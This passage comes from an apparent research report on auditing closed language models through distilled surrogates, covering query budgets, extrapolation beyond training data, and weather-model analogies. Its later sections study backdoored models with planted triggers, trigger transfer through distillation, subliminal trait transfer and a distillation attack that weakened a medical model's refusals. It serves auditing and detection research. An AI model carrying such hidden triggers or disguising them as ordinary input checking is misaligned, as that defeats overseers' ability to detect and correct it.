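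### Counting the queries

Those figures leave out the queries used to train the surrogate. Suppose training took 25,000 answers from the original model, far fewer than the 200,000 that Chi and colleagues used. If the auditor had instead used those queries for malware requests and graded the answers, the standard error would have been about 0.21 points, a fifth of the standard error with the surrogate and 500 paired prompts.

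Running the surrogate on a million prompts instead of 10,000 raises the value of the 500 paired prompts only from 1,073 direct tests to about 1,140, because the remaining error comes from the discrepancy. At best, the 5% surrogate makes each paired prompt worth about 2.3 direct tests. For a single question, the auditor would need a budget of more than about 44,600 queries before it made sense to use 25,000 of them for training. With that many queries, direct tests alone would give a standard error of 0.15 points, which is more precision than most audits need.

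Engineers face the same trade-off. *Context-aware learning of hierarchies of low-fidelity models for multi-fidelity uncertainty quantification* (Farcaş, Peherstorfer and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the training runs from the total computing budget and then finds the best split. Under the paper's assumptions, the best number of training runs has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the budget. Beyond that limit, any further runs of the full simulation should go into the estimate itself. On simulations of turbulence in a fusion reactor, where one run took about 411 seconds on 32 processor cores, the method cut the computing time from 72 days to about four hours. Those simulations had only 12 uncertain inputs, whereas a surrogate for a language model must handle an enormous variety of prompts and will usually need far more training data to reach the same correlation.

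The auditor can get more from the training answers by using them twice, first to train surrogates and then to correct their results. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes how to do this. The auditor trains several surrogates, each on all but one part of the answers, and corrects each with the part left out of its training. If the 25,000 prompts were a random sample of malware requests, and the surrogates were as good as the 5% one, this could reduce the standard error from 0.21 to about 0.14 points. That improves on direct tests without extra queries, although the auditor has to pay to train several models. The method doesn't work if the training prompts were ordinary conversations and the audit is about malware.

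The correction is valid for any source of predictions, so the auditor could skip distillation and use an existing open model, which needs no training queries. In Chlenski and colleagues' comparison, existing models typically shared 72% of their variation on yes-or-no questions, compared with 56% for failures in the 5% example. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since models that answer ordinary questions alike may still refuse different requests. But an auditor should at least try the correction with the base model before using 25,000 queries to improve it.

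### When a surrogate pays

Training takes the same number of queries however many questions the auditor asks, so a surrogate makes more sense for a large audit. In the example, 500 paired prompts replaced 1,073 direct tests, saving 573 queries per question. At that rate, the savings exceed the 25,000 queries used for training after 44 questions. An audit of 100 questions would take 75,000 queries with the surrogate and about 107,000 without it.

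The savings depend on the questions requiring different prompts, such as prompts in different languages or for different types of request. If the questions all concern the same prompts, the auditor can grade one set of the original's answers for malware, then for flattery, then for medical errors, without sending another query. Each new group of prompts also needs its own paired prompts, because the discrepancy may differ between groups. The savings also assume that the surrogate predicts failures equally well in every group.

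A surrogate is more likely to save money when direct tests are expensive. If a test of an AI agent costs as much as 100 short answers, then 25,000 short answers cost as much as 250 agent tests, and the surrogate could pay for itself on the first question. This would work only if a surrogate trained on short answers could predict which agent tasks the original fails, and an auditor would have to check that with paired tests before relying on it.

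The other reason to use a surrogate is to run tests that the interface doesn't allow, such as fine-tuning the model or computing its gradients. Without direct tests, the auditor can't compare costs and has no paired results with which to estimate the discrepancy or correct for it. Reporting the surrogate's result unchanged assumes that the discrepancy is zero. The work on unlearning suggests that this assumption can be badly wrong for latent capabilities, which may not transfer to the surrogate at all.

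The auditor could get some of the missing information from open models. They could distill several of them in the same way as the closed one, fine-tune each original and its surrogate on the same data, and measure how much the results differ. This would provide the kind of outside knowledge about the discrepancy that O'Hagan's modeller needed. The auditor would still have to assume that the closed model behaves like the open ones, and that assumption is harder to defend if the closed model is much more capable than any of them.

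## Inputs outside the training range

Paired prompts correct a surrogate's result only for the population the auditor drew them from. An auditor may want to use the surrogate on other inputs, such as a new style of jailbreak or a task that nobody has given the original model. Weather forecasters, climate scientists and AI researchers have tested how well a model's accuracy on familiar inputs carries over to unfamiliar ones.

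### Support, interpolation and extrapolation

The *support* of a surrogate's training data is the range of inputs that the data cover. Predicting the output for an input within that range is *interpolation*, and doing so for an input beyond it is *extrapolation*. In the earlier climate example, the emulator's six training runs had solar constants from 1100 to 1300, so a prediction at 1225 is an interpolation and one at 1400 is an extrapolation. With a correlation length of 50, the correlation between the outputs at 1300 and 1400 is $e^{-4}$, or about 0.02, so the prediction at 1400 is little more than an extension of the emulator's straight-line trend. The standard deviation there is roughly 9.6 degrees or more, which is large enough for the modeller to see that the prediction is uncertain, but it is calculated on the assumption that the trend stays straight.

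An input with several variables can be within the usual range on each one and still be a combination absent from the training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The southerly wind and the humidity were both high for the region but not unprecedented. Together they produced a greater northward flow of moisture than any in the training data for that region.

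A stricter boundary for the support is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs. But the hull is hard to compute for systems with many variables, and prompts can't be averaged at all. For example, a surrogate's training prompts might include requests for poems and requests for malware, but no requests for malware written as poems. There is no agreed rule for deciding whether such a request is inside the support.

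Researchers usually test a model on held-out data, a random part of the collected data that they keep out of training. This measures interpolation. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that the surrogate and the original disagree on prompt $x$. A held-out test estimates the average of $e$ over the training population $D$, whereas the audit depends on its average over the audit population $A$. If no prompt is more than $w$ times as common in $A$ as in $D$, then

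$$\mathbb{E}_A[e] \le w\,\mathbb{E}_D[e].$$

If harmful requests make up 0.1% of the training conversations and the audit consists entirely of such requests, $w$ is 1,000. A held-out disagreement of 0.1% is then compatible with 100% disagreement in the audit. If the training population contains no harmful requests, $w$ is infinite, and reversing all the surrogate's decisions about harmful requests would not change its held-out score.

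The validation protocol avoids this problem by drawing its test prompts from the audit population. That works for kinds of prompt the auditor already knows about and can send to the original model, but for any other kind the auditor is extrapolating.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

AI weather models provide some of the best evidence on extrapolation, because researchers can remove a type of event from the training data and test how the model forecasts it. These models are neural networks trained on a reconstruction of several decades of past weather. They run far faster than physics-based simulations and are often more accurate on average.

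Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with the weather model FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They took the training data for 1979 to 2015 and removed every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5. They also prepared four other training sets for comparison, trained five models on each set, and tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

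| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| Category 3 to 5 cyclones removed everywhere | Far too weak |
| Strong cyclones removed in the western Pacific only | Many western Pacific storms correctly reach Category 5 |
| Strong cyclones removed in the North Atlantic only | Many North Atlantic storms correctly reach Category 5 |

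For Hurricane Lee in 2023, for example, almost all the forecasts from models trained with strong cyclones reached Category 5, which in these data means a pressure below 970 hPa. In every forecast from the models trained without them, Lee weakened at first and then slowly recovered, and its pressure never fell below 980 hPa in five days. When the researchers started these models from a storm already stronger than anything in their training data, the models forecast that it would weaken.

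The usual scores did not reveal the problem. The models trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones, and on the paths of the Category 5 storms. Removing the same amount of data at random did no harm, so the missing storms caused the problem rather than the smaller training set.

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still included many equally low-pressure storms outside the tropics. These didn't help, apparently because a different process drives them and their winds relate differently to pressure. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. For 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, the models trained without that basin's strong cyclones did about as well as those trained on all the data.

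The Dubai storm fits the same pattern. It brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over the area around the city, where the maximum in the training data was 33 mm. Two of the three AI models that Sun and colleagues examined forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A model could do this by extrapolating from weaker local storms or by learning from similar storms elsewhere that were at least as strong, which the researchers call *translocation*. They found evidence of translocation and none of extrapolation but, unlike in the cyclone experiment, they did not retrain the models from scratch.

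For an auditor, this suggests asking whether the training prompts include requests that the original handles in the same way as the new ones, even if they look different. A surrogate trained on the original's refusals to write malware in English might predict its refusals in Portuguese. But the original can handle two prompts differently even when they share a topic.

### A dispute about record-breaking weather

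Researchers still disagree about how general the problem is. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected cases from 2018 and 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a location broke its record for that month. The 2020 data alone contained 162,751 heat records, counting neighbouring locations separately. Most of the AI models forecast temperature better on average than the leading physics-based model, but the physics-based model was better on the records at almost all forecast ranges. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft cap.

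*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison was unfair. Those AI models were trained to minimize squared error, so each forecast estimates the average outcome. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, the forecast that minimizes squared error is 39, which is below a record of 40. The physics-based forecast was a single simulated outcome, which can reach the extremes.

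Researchers compared AI models that produce a range of possible outcomes with an equivalent set of physics-based simulations, using heat records from 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every physics-based simulation, compared with 9% to 17% for the best AI model. A standard statistical correction reduced the share for the physics-based simulations to between 9% and 16%, but the AI models still did better on the main scores for extreme heat.

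Wessel and colleagues' results seem to settle which kind of model now forecasts record heat better. They don't show that AI models can extrapolate from weaker events, because heat that sets a record in one place may be ordinary elsewhere in the training data. The cyclone experiment, by contrast, removed strong storms worldwide from the training data.

An auditor who recorded only the surrogate's most likely answer to each prompt would make a similar mistake, because they would miss failures that happen less than half the time.

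Cyclones remain difficult even for the newer AI weather models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the best AI model predicted storm locations better than physics-based simulations for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but still underestimated peak winds. Its developers had first trained it on a data set that understates cyclone winds, then fine-tuned it on one with stronger winds, but its predicted wind speeds stayed close to those in the first data set. A surrogate may similarly keep its base model's behavior even after distillation.

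Better data appear to help a great deal. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents a global model trained on general weather data and a database of cyclones. It is the first global AI model to predict cyclone intensity better than specialized regional models do.

### New emission scenarios

Climate scientists test emulators on emission scenarios they left out of training. Simulating one scenario in full can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so they want emulators to handle scenarios nobody has simulated.

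Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, compared deep networks with a much simpler method called linear pattern scaling. It first estimates global warming $\hat T_t$ in year $t$ from cumulative carbon dioxide emissions $C_t$, and then estimates the local climate $\hat y_{i,t}$ at each place $i$ from global warming:

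$$\hat T_t = a + b\,C_t, \qquad \hat y_{i,t} = a_i + b_i\,\hat T_t.$$

On a standard benchmark, these straight lines beat a deep network with 100 million parameters on three of four climate variables, including temperature and rainfall. Part of the reason was that the benchmark averaged only three simulations per scenario, which left noise in the data, and a flexible network can fit natural fluctuations as if they were effects of emissions. When Lütjens and colleagues averaged 50 simulations per scenario, using a different climate model, a deep network did better on rainfall, but the straight lines still did better on temperature.

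An auditor who stores one sampled answer per prompt has a similar problem, since the surrogate may fit random variation in those answers. The result is also a reason to compare any surrogate with a simple baseline, such as a classifier that predicts from the prompt whether the original model will refuse.

The benchmark's test scenario was new to the emulators, but its emissions fall between those of the low and high scenarios used for training. Success on it is therefore evidence that they can interpolate. An auditor who tests a surrogate on a "new" category of requests should likewise check whether the category lies between familiar ones.

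Pattern scaling also breaks down, according to Lütjens and colleagues, for the local effects of aerosols, some rainfall events, and "overshoot" scenarios, in which warming passes a target and then falls back. Overshoot is a problem because the equations give the same local climate for a given level of global warming, whether the world is heating up or cooling down. Every temperature in such a scenario may be inside the training range even though the path is new. The equivalent for a language model might be a long conversation made up of ordinary messages in an unusual sequence.

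### What modellers do at the limit

A modeller can state the range of inputs for which an emulator has passed its tests and use the full simulator outside that range. Physics-based simulators have limits too, but forecasters have some reason to trust them beyond past observations because the equations describe processes that continue to operate under record-breaking conditions.

Researchers have tried to give AI weather models some of the same advantage by building in physical constraints. In the cyclone experiment, Sun and colleagues checked one such constraint, a balance between wind and pressure that holds in real cyclones. Near the storm's centre, forecasts from the models trained with and without strong cyclones violated it about equally. The violation therefore probably doesn't explain why the models trained without strong cyclones failed, and enforcing the balance might not have helped.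 Giving rare events more weight in training wouldn't help either if the data contain none.

Sun and colleagues see more promise in producing the missing data. A fast AI model could predict which physics-based simulations are heading towards an extreme storm. Researchers would then use their computing time on those simulations and add the results to the training data. An auditor could similarly use a surrogate to choose unusual prompts for the original model. But auditors have no counterpart to the physical constraints, because nobody knows of equations that a chatbot's refusals must obey.

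### Imitations of ChatGPT

The best-known test of coverage in language models comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). At the time, many developers believed they could cheaply match ChatGPT by training open models on its answers. The researchers trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and on other public collections of its answers. Crowd workers compared the best imitation's answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitation's answers as equal or better.

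Tests of particular skills gave different results. The researchers measured accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. They also trained separate imitations on about 6,000 similar questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated.

| Training data | Score, 7 billion parameters | Score, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
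| Broad collection of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Targeted factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the targeted data closed more than half of the larger model's gap with ChatGPT, while training on the much larger broad collection made both models worse. The models trained on the broad collection had learned ChatGPT's style instead. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation trained on the most data also used a list 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the base model and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself.

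An auditor who judged these imitations by how their answers read would have overestimated how much they could reveal about ChatGPT's knowledge. But the experiment is old, and its base models were weak. Open models now start with far more knowledge. In Chi and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the surrogates came close to GPT-5-Chat in answer quality, although their base model was already nearly as good. Later distillation has therefore done much to close the gap in general ability, partly through better base models, but this does not show whether a surrogate copies behaviour missing from its data.

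More recent work suggests that gaps in the data still matter. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) write that a distilled model can match its original on ordinary tasks and still differ in truthfulness and ethical judgment. They suggest that one cause may be that the training data contain few examples of such behaviour. Further training on pairs of good and bad answers improved their distilled models' ethics scores by 5% to 9%, with little loss elsewhere, though these models had at most 1.2 billion parameters, which is small. The method pushes a model towards desirable answers, so an auditor who used it might end up with a surrogate that behaves better than the original.

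### A medical model copied from harmless answers

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* reports a test of a surrogate whose training data contained no harmful requests. The researchers collected 25,000 answers to harmless medical questions from Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and used them to fine-tune an open Llama model. They then sent 50 harmful requests to Meditron-7B, the fine-tuned Llama model and the original Llama model. An automatic classifier labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

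| Model | Unsafe answers to 50 requests | Unsafe rate on 5,000 further requests |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 43 | 65% |
| Original | 33 | 49% |
| Base model without fine-tuning | 23 | 48% |

On the larger set, an auditor would have estimated the original's failure rate more accurately by testing the base model instead of the distilled surrogate. The base model's close match to the original may be a coincidence, but the result shows that training a surrogate on a model's answers can make it behave less like that model on other inputs.

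The surrogate and the original received different labels on ten of the 50 requests. Since the surrogate gave exactly ten more unsafe answers, it must have been the only unsafe one on all ten. It would therefore have missed none of the original's failures. But the original also failed on 33 of the 43 requests where the surrogate failed, or 77%. Labelling every request unsafe would have been right 66% of the time, so the surrogate would have added little to a search for the original's failures.

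Fifty requests is a small set. If they were a random sample of harmful requests, the 95% interval for the gap between the surrogate and the original would run from about 9 to 31 percentage points, which is enough to show the direction of the error but not its size.

The labels are a bigger worry. The study also reports that the original gave a substantive answer to only seven of the 50 requests (14%). If that is right, the classifier must have labelled at least 26 of the original's refusals as unsafe, and the gap between the models may be much larger or smaller than it looks.

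It is also unclear how much of the surrogate's behaviour came from copying this particular model. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and here the surrogate's unsafe rate rose from 76% after training on 5,000 answers to 86% after 10,000. To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of copying, the researchers could have trained a control student on harmless medical answers from another source. If it became equally unsafe, fine-tuning alone would explain the result.

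The surrogate also wasn't a close copy of the original on harmless questions. By one standard measure of similarity in meaning, its answers were less like the original's than the base model's were (0.42 against 0.50), although the surrogate did slightly better on another measure. The study is therefore good evidence that an auditor can't assume refusals will transfer from harmless data, but it isn't a clean test of how an otherwise accurate surrogate behaves outside its training range.

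### Why safe behaviour may be harder to copy

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* They had GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model, carry out tasks in simulated customer-records software in two versions, one with safety rules in its instructions and one without. The rules included telling the user before saving personal information and warning them about invalid email addresses. The researchers then trained a small Llama model to imitate GPT-5.2 in each version and measured how far its actions differed from GPT-5.2's.

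| Original | Error on types of task in the training data | Error on new types of task |
|---|---|---|
| With safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Without safety rules | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The two surrogates were about equally accurate on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the error rose by 57% for the surrogate of the original with safety rules, but by only 7% for the surrogate of the one without. An auditor who validated the first surrogate on familiar tasks would have had no warning of this increase. The same pattern appeared when a neural network imitated different ways of flying a simulated quadcopter. With new destinations, the error was 25 if the original ignored safety, 145 if it avoided forbidden regions, and 194 if it was prepared for disturbances to its flight.

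Slutzky and colleagues explain this by saying that doing a task safely depends on the details of the task in a more complicated way than simply completing it does. If an agent only has to create an account, a slightly different request calls for slightly different actions. But if it must also follow safety rules, one invalid character in an email address may mean that it should stop and warn the user.

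They express this with the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest change in correct behaviour per unit of change in the task. A short argument shows why it matters for a surrogate. Suppose the surrogate $g$ exactly matches the original $f$ on a training task $\theta_0$, and a new task $\theta$ is at distance $d$ from it. If neither model's behaviour changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, each can have moved by at most $Ld$, so

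$$\lVert f(\theta) - g(\theta) \rVert \le 2Ld.$$

If safety rules make $L$ ten times as large, the training tasks have to be ten times as close together to give the same guarantee. When tasks vary in three independent ways, that requires about 1,000 times as many tasks.

Slutzky and colleagues prove that safety requirements can raise the Lipschitz constant by an arbitrarily large factor in some simple control problems, where the agent has to cope with the worst disturbances of a given size. Their general lower bound on the factor is sometimes less than one, so in those cases safety requirements might make no difference or even lower the constant. In their simulations, however, the constant was consistently larger with safety requirements. The theory doesn't cover language models. The customer-records experiment used a surrogate with only one billion parameters, and a larger one might do better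 on new tasks.

### Adding refusals and harmful requests

An auditor could address the problem in the medical study by adding harmful requests and the original model's refusals to the surrogate's training data. This would probably help. Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models produced less toxic text as they trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations, because they learned to decline in a similar way. Targeted data also improved answers to factual questions.

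The auditor would also need to include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. A surrogate trained on refusals to explain how a poison works, but not on answers to a toxicology student's questions, may learn to refuse the whole topic. Even when the training prompts cover both kinds of request well, the surrogate may copy refusals imperfectly, as Hasan's Qwen surrogate did after training on prompts that included borderline requests.

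Extending the training range in this way also means sending the original model the requests that the audit is about. If the auditor chose those requests at random, the answers already give a direct estimate of the original's failure rate. The surrogate is more useful if what it learned carries over to requests that the auditor hasn't sent.

An auditor could test this by copying the design of the cyclone experiment. Suppose the auditor has the original's answers to 500 requests in each of ten categories, such as malware, fraud and weapons, and sets aside 100 from each category for testing. For each category, the auditor trains one surrogate without that category's requests and a control that instead leaves out 400 random requests from the other nine. If both predict the original's answers to the category's test requests about equally well, the surrogate has learned something about refusals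 that applies beyond the categories it trained on. The test takes 20 training runs but no further queries to the original.

Passing the test would be evidence about new categories that are roughly as similar to the ten as the ten are to each other. It would be much weaker evidence about a jailbreak designed to be unlike any known prompt, and no evidence about a trigger that never appears in the training prompts. On extreme weather, Sun and colleagues write that "the burden of proof is on anyone who claims" a model can extrapolate. An auditor who can't meet that burden can still report the result for the categories tested, as a modeller would state an emulator's valid range. The auditor can then send the remaining prompts to the original model.

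## Rare, conditional and latent behaviour

Some of the behaviour that most worries auditors seldom appears in a model's answers. A *rare* behaviour can occur on many prompts but usually doesn't, as when a model writes malware once in 10,000 attempts. A *conditional* behaviour occurs reliably, but only after a trigger. For example, a model might write insecure code only for users who mention a particular company. A conditional behaviour is called a *backdoor* if someone planted the trigger. A *latent* capability doesn't show on any prompt the auditor tries, but a little further training brings it out. For example, a model that has learned to refuse all questions about nerve agents may still contain the information needed to answer them.

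### What random queries miss

Srivastava's formula gives the chance that random prompts all miss a trigger. If the trigger appears in one of every million prompts, an auditor who sends the original 100,000 random prompts will miss it about 90% of the time ($0.999999^{100{,}000} \approx 0.905$). The auditor would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

The same formula applies to a behaviour that occurs by chance in one of every million answers, but repeating prompts helps the auditor find only the chance behaviour. If the auditor sends 10,000 prompts ten times each, a chance behaviour has 100,000 opportunities to occur. A trigger has only 10,000 opportunities to appear, because repeating a prompt does not add a trigger to it, and the probability of missing the trigger rises to 99%.

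A trigger may also be rarer than one in a million. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{20}$ five-word phrases, any of which could be a trigger. Other triggers are common. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, and a random sample of conversations would reveal this behaviour quickly. An auditor who can guess the type of trigger, such as names, dates or companies, can also set off the behaviour much sooner by writing prompts full of examples of that type.

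The prompts used to train a surrogate are also likely to miss rare triggers. If a trigger appears in one in a million prompts, a random sample of 200,000, the number Chi and colleagues used, has only an 18% chance of containing it. Without the trigger in its training prompts, the surrogate can reproduce the triggered behaviour only if the original model's answers to other prompts carry some trace of it.

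### Triggers missing from the training prompts

Mansurov and colleagues tested whether such traces are enough. They trained Qwen and Gemma models to give a fixed refusal whenever a trigger appeared, then distilled each model into a surrogate of the same size and a smaller one. The surrogates learned from answers to 3,000 ordinary questions. One trigger was the nonsense word "BadMagic" and two were five-digit numbers. The fourth was a combination of the common words "name", "difference" and "many", scattered through the prompt. It transferred best:

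| Surrogate | Triggered prompts refused after text-only distillation | Triggered prompts refused after probability distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same size as the original | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen, smaller | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma, same size as the original | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, smaller | 0.0% | 56.5% |
| Average | 1.1% | 57.5% |

The originals refused nearly all of these prompts, but the text-only surrogates refused about as rarely as their base models did. Across all four triggers, the surrogates trained on probabilities refused 31% of triggered prompts on average. Both methods used the same questions and answers, so the difference between them came from the probabilities.

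Another measurement suggests how the probabilities carried information about the trigger. Even on prompts without the trigger, the originals gave each token of the refusal sentence a typical probability of about 0.76 for Qwen and 0.61 for Gemma, once the sentence's earlier tokens were in place. The planted refusal had therefore partly spread to ordinary prompts. Sampled answers would seldom show this, but the original might assign a slightly higher probability to starting a refusal, and a higher one still when a question happened to contain one of the trigger words.

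It isn't clear, though, that the surrogates learned the trigger itself. Mansurov and colleagues compared triggered prompts with ordinary ones, not with prompts that had other words inserted at random. The scattered trigger words made the prompts ungrammatical, and some surrogates responded that they didn't understand the question. The surrogates may have learned to refuse strange prompts in general. Most of the figures also come from a single training run.

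Even when the triggered behaviour transfers, an auditor could misread it. In 14 of 60 surrogate refusals that Mansurov and colleagues examined, the stated reason was the trigger itself, for instance that "BadMagic" isn't valid in a database query. To an auditor who didn't know about the trigger, this would look like sensible input checking.

Knowledge passed through text more easily. Mansurov and colleagues trained other originals on the questions and answers of GPQA, a set of hard science questions. After text-only distillation on unrelated questions, the surrogates' average score rose from 26.3% to 31.1%. The originals averaged 60.6%, so the surrogates gained about a seventh of their advantage. That gain is roughly ten of the 198 test questions, which could be luck. The evidence from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, is stronger. The smaller Qwen surrogate scored 57.3%,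 compared with 49.2% for a control student that learned from a model without the benchmark training. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that benchmark training shifts a model's outputs on many kinds of prompts, whereas a backdoor changes them mainly when the trigger is present.

An outside auditor who receives only text is unlikely to find a backdoor through a surrogate. An auditor who already knows the trigger doesn't need a surrogate, since a few queries to the original model will show whether the trigger works. A surrogate could help find an unknown trigger, because the auditor can search its weights with tools that the closed model's interface doesn't allow, but only if the surrogate contains the trigger. In these experiments, text-only surrogates behaved much the same on triggered prompts as models that had never been exposed to the backdoor. An auditor who put the chance of a backdoor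 at 5% before testing such a surrogate should still put it at 5% after a clean result.

Text alone can pass on a trigger, and more text can partly make up for missing probabilities, at least when the student and the original share a base model. Dubiński and colleagues had the model that answered women in French write sequences of numbers, then trained students from the same base model on those sequences. Students trained on 90,000 sequences with the original's probabilities answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never on prompts with men's names. A student trained on 4.5 million sequences without the probabilities gave no French answers until about 3.4 million sequences, then peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%.

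### Triggers present in the training prompts

An auditor might try to solve the problem by including likely triggers in the training prompts. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied what a surrogate learns in that case. The originals refused any request that contained the trigger string "tq", which always came at the end of the request in one version of the experiment and at a random position in the other. The surrogates trained on both the text and the probabilities for 3,000 prompts, 150 (5%) of which included the trigger.

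Sumit and colleagues also tested six other two-letter strings, such as "zx" and "qv". Comparing them with "tq" shows whether a model reacts to the trigger or to any odd string. The table gives the share of prompts refused, averaged over three runs:

| Model family and trigger position | Original, "tq" | Original, other strings | Surrogate, "tq" | Surrogate, other strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3% | 51.4% | 16.1% | 18.6% |
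| Qwen, end | 99.5% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 43.7% |
| Llama, random | 99.5% | 38.3% | 47.4% | 28.4% |
| Llama, end | 100.0% | 70.6% | 96.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma, random | 99.9% | 14.1% | 79.2% | 25.5% |
| Gemma, end | 99.7% | 13.1% | 97.4% | 16.9% |

The inputs that triggered the surrogates often differed from those that triggered their originals. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, the Llama surrogate refused almost only prompts containing "tq", while its original also refused most prompts with other strings. An auditor studying that surrogate would correctly conclude that "tq" causes refusals, but would greatly underestimate the range of other strings that also cause them.

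The surrogates also differed from the originals when the trigger's position changed. Gemma originals that had learned the trigger at the end of a request also reacted when it was in the middle, in 44%, 84% and 89% of cases in the three runs. Their surrogates did so in only 10% to 14% of cases. The surrogates had trained on examples with "tq" at the end, and their behaviour followed those examples.

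The surrogates also refused prompts without the trigger more often than the originals did, so an auditor relying on them would have overestimated how often the originals refuse such prompts. When the trigger's position was random, the Gemma surrogates refused 26% of prompts with other strings, compared with 14% for the originals. The Qwen surrogates refused 12% of requests with nothing added, compared with 2% for the originals.

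Sumit and colleagues tested how much of the surrogates' behaviour came from the originals by training control students on the same prompts without any original. The controls learned from human-written answers to the ordinary prompts and from the fixed refusal on the 150 triggered ones. With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma controls refused 87% to 93% of triggered prompts and distinguished "tq" from other strings nearly as well as the surrogates did, so the 150 examples alone were enough to teach them the trigger. The Qwen control, built on a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, didn't learn it.

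If all the answers come from the closed model, 150 refusals of harmless requests are direct evidence about that model, whatever the surrogate does. But if an auditor adds public conversations or another model's answers to improve the surrogate, and someone has planted a trigger in that material, the surrogate can acquire a backdoor that the closed model never had. The auditor can check for this by training a control student on the added material alone.

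Surrogates could learn a trigger from text alone when the training prompts included it. With the trigger at the end, Qwen surrogates trained only on their original's text refused 62% of triggered prompts, compared with about 10% for the control and 95% for surrogates also trained on the original's probabilities. The text-only surrogate and the control were trained on identical refusals, so the difference between them came from the other 2,850 answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that another model's writing is easier for a small model to imitate than human writing, which leaves more capacity for the few triggered examples.

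The number of examples also mattered. With the trigger at the end, the Qwen surrogate learned it from 150 triggered prompts but not from 60. Without any triggered prompts, no surrogate in any of the three families reacted to "tq" more than to other strings. To collect 150 examples of a one-in-a-million trigger by chance, an auditor would need about 150 million prompts. The auditor would then have 150 strange refusals and could find the trigger without a surrogate, by looking at what the refused prompts had in common.

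### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Some traits do reach a student through text that has nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. The researcher tells a model that it loves cats, asks it to continue lists of numbers, and discards any answer that contains something other than numbers. A fresh copy of the same model, fine-tuned on 10,000 of these lists, starts to name the cat as its favourite animal.

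If this worked on closed models, an auditor might detect a hidden trait without finding a prompt that reveals it. But Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on a shared base model. For instance, a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

A short calculation shows why a shared base model helps. Suppose fine-tuning gave the original its trait by adding a small change $\Delta$ to the base model's weights. On any input, the original's outputs then differ from the base model's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that starts from the same base model and takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference will change its weights in the direction $J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the original's own change is

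$$\Delta^{\mathsf T}\left(J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta\right) = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the original's weights, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives are different and the calculation no longer guarantees this.

Several experiments support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models and found no transfer in either direction. For example, OLMo students trained on numbers from a tiger-loving Qwen model chose tigers 6.2% of the time, down from 11.3% before training. Dubiński and colleagues found the same for a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. Text-only distillation on these answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of another copy of the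 Qwen model from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A Nemotron model, from a different developer, scored 9.5%, about the same as its control.

Researchers disagree about what else the effect depends on. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights. In their experiments, transfer was strongest with an intermediate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 20% under one that identified it as ChatGPT.

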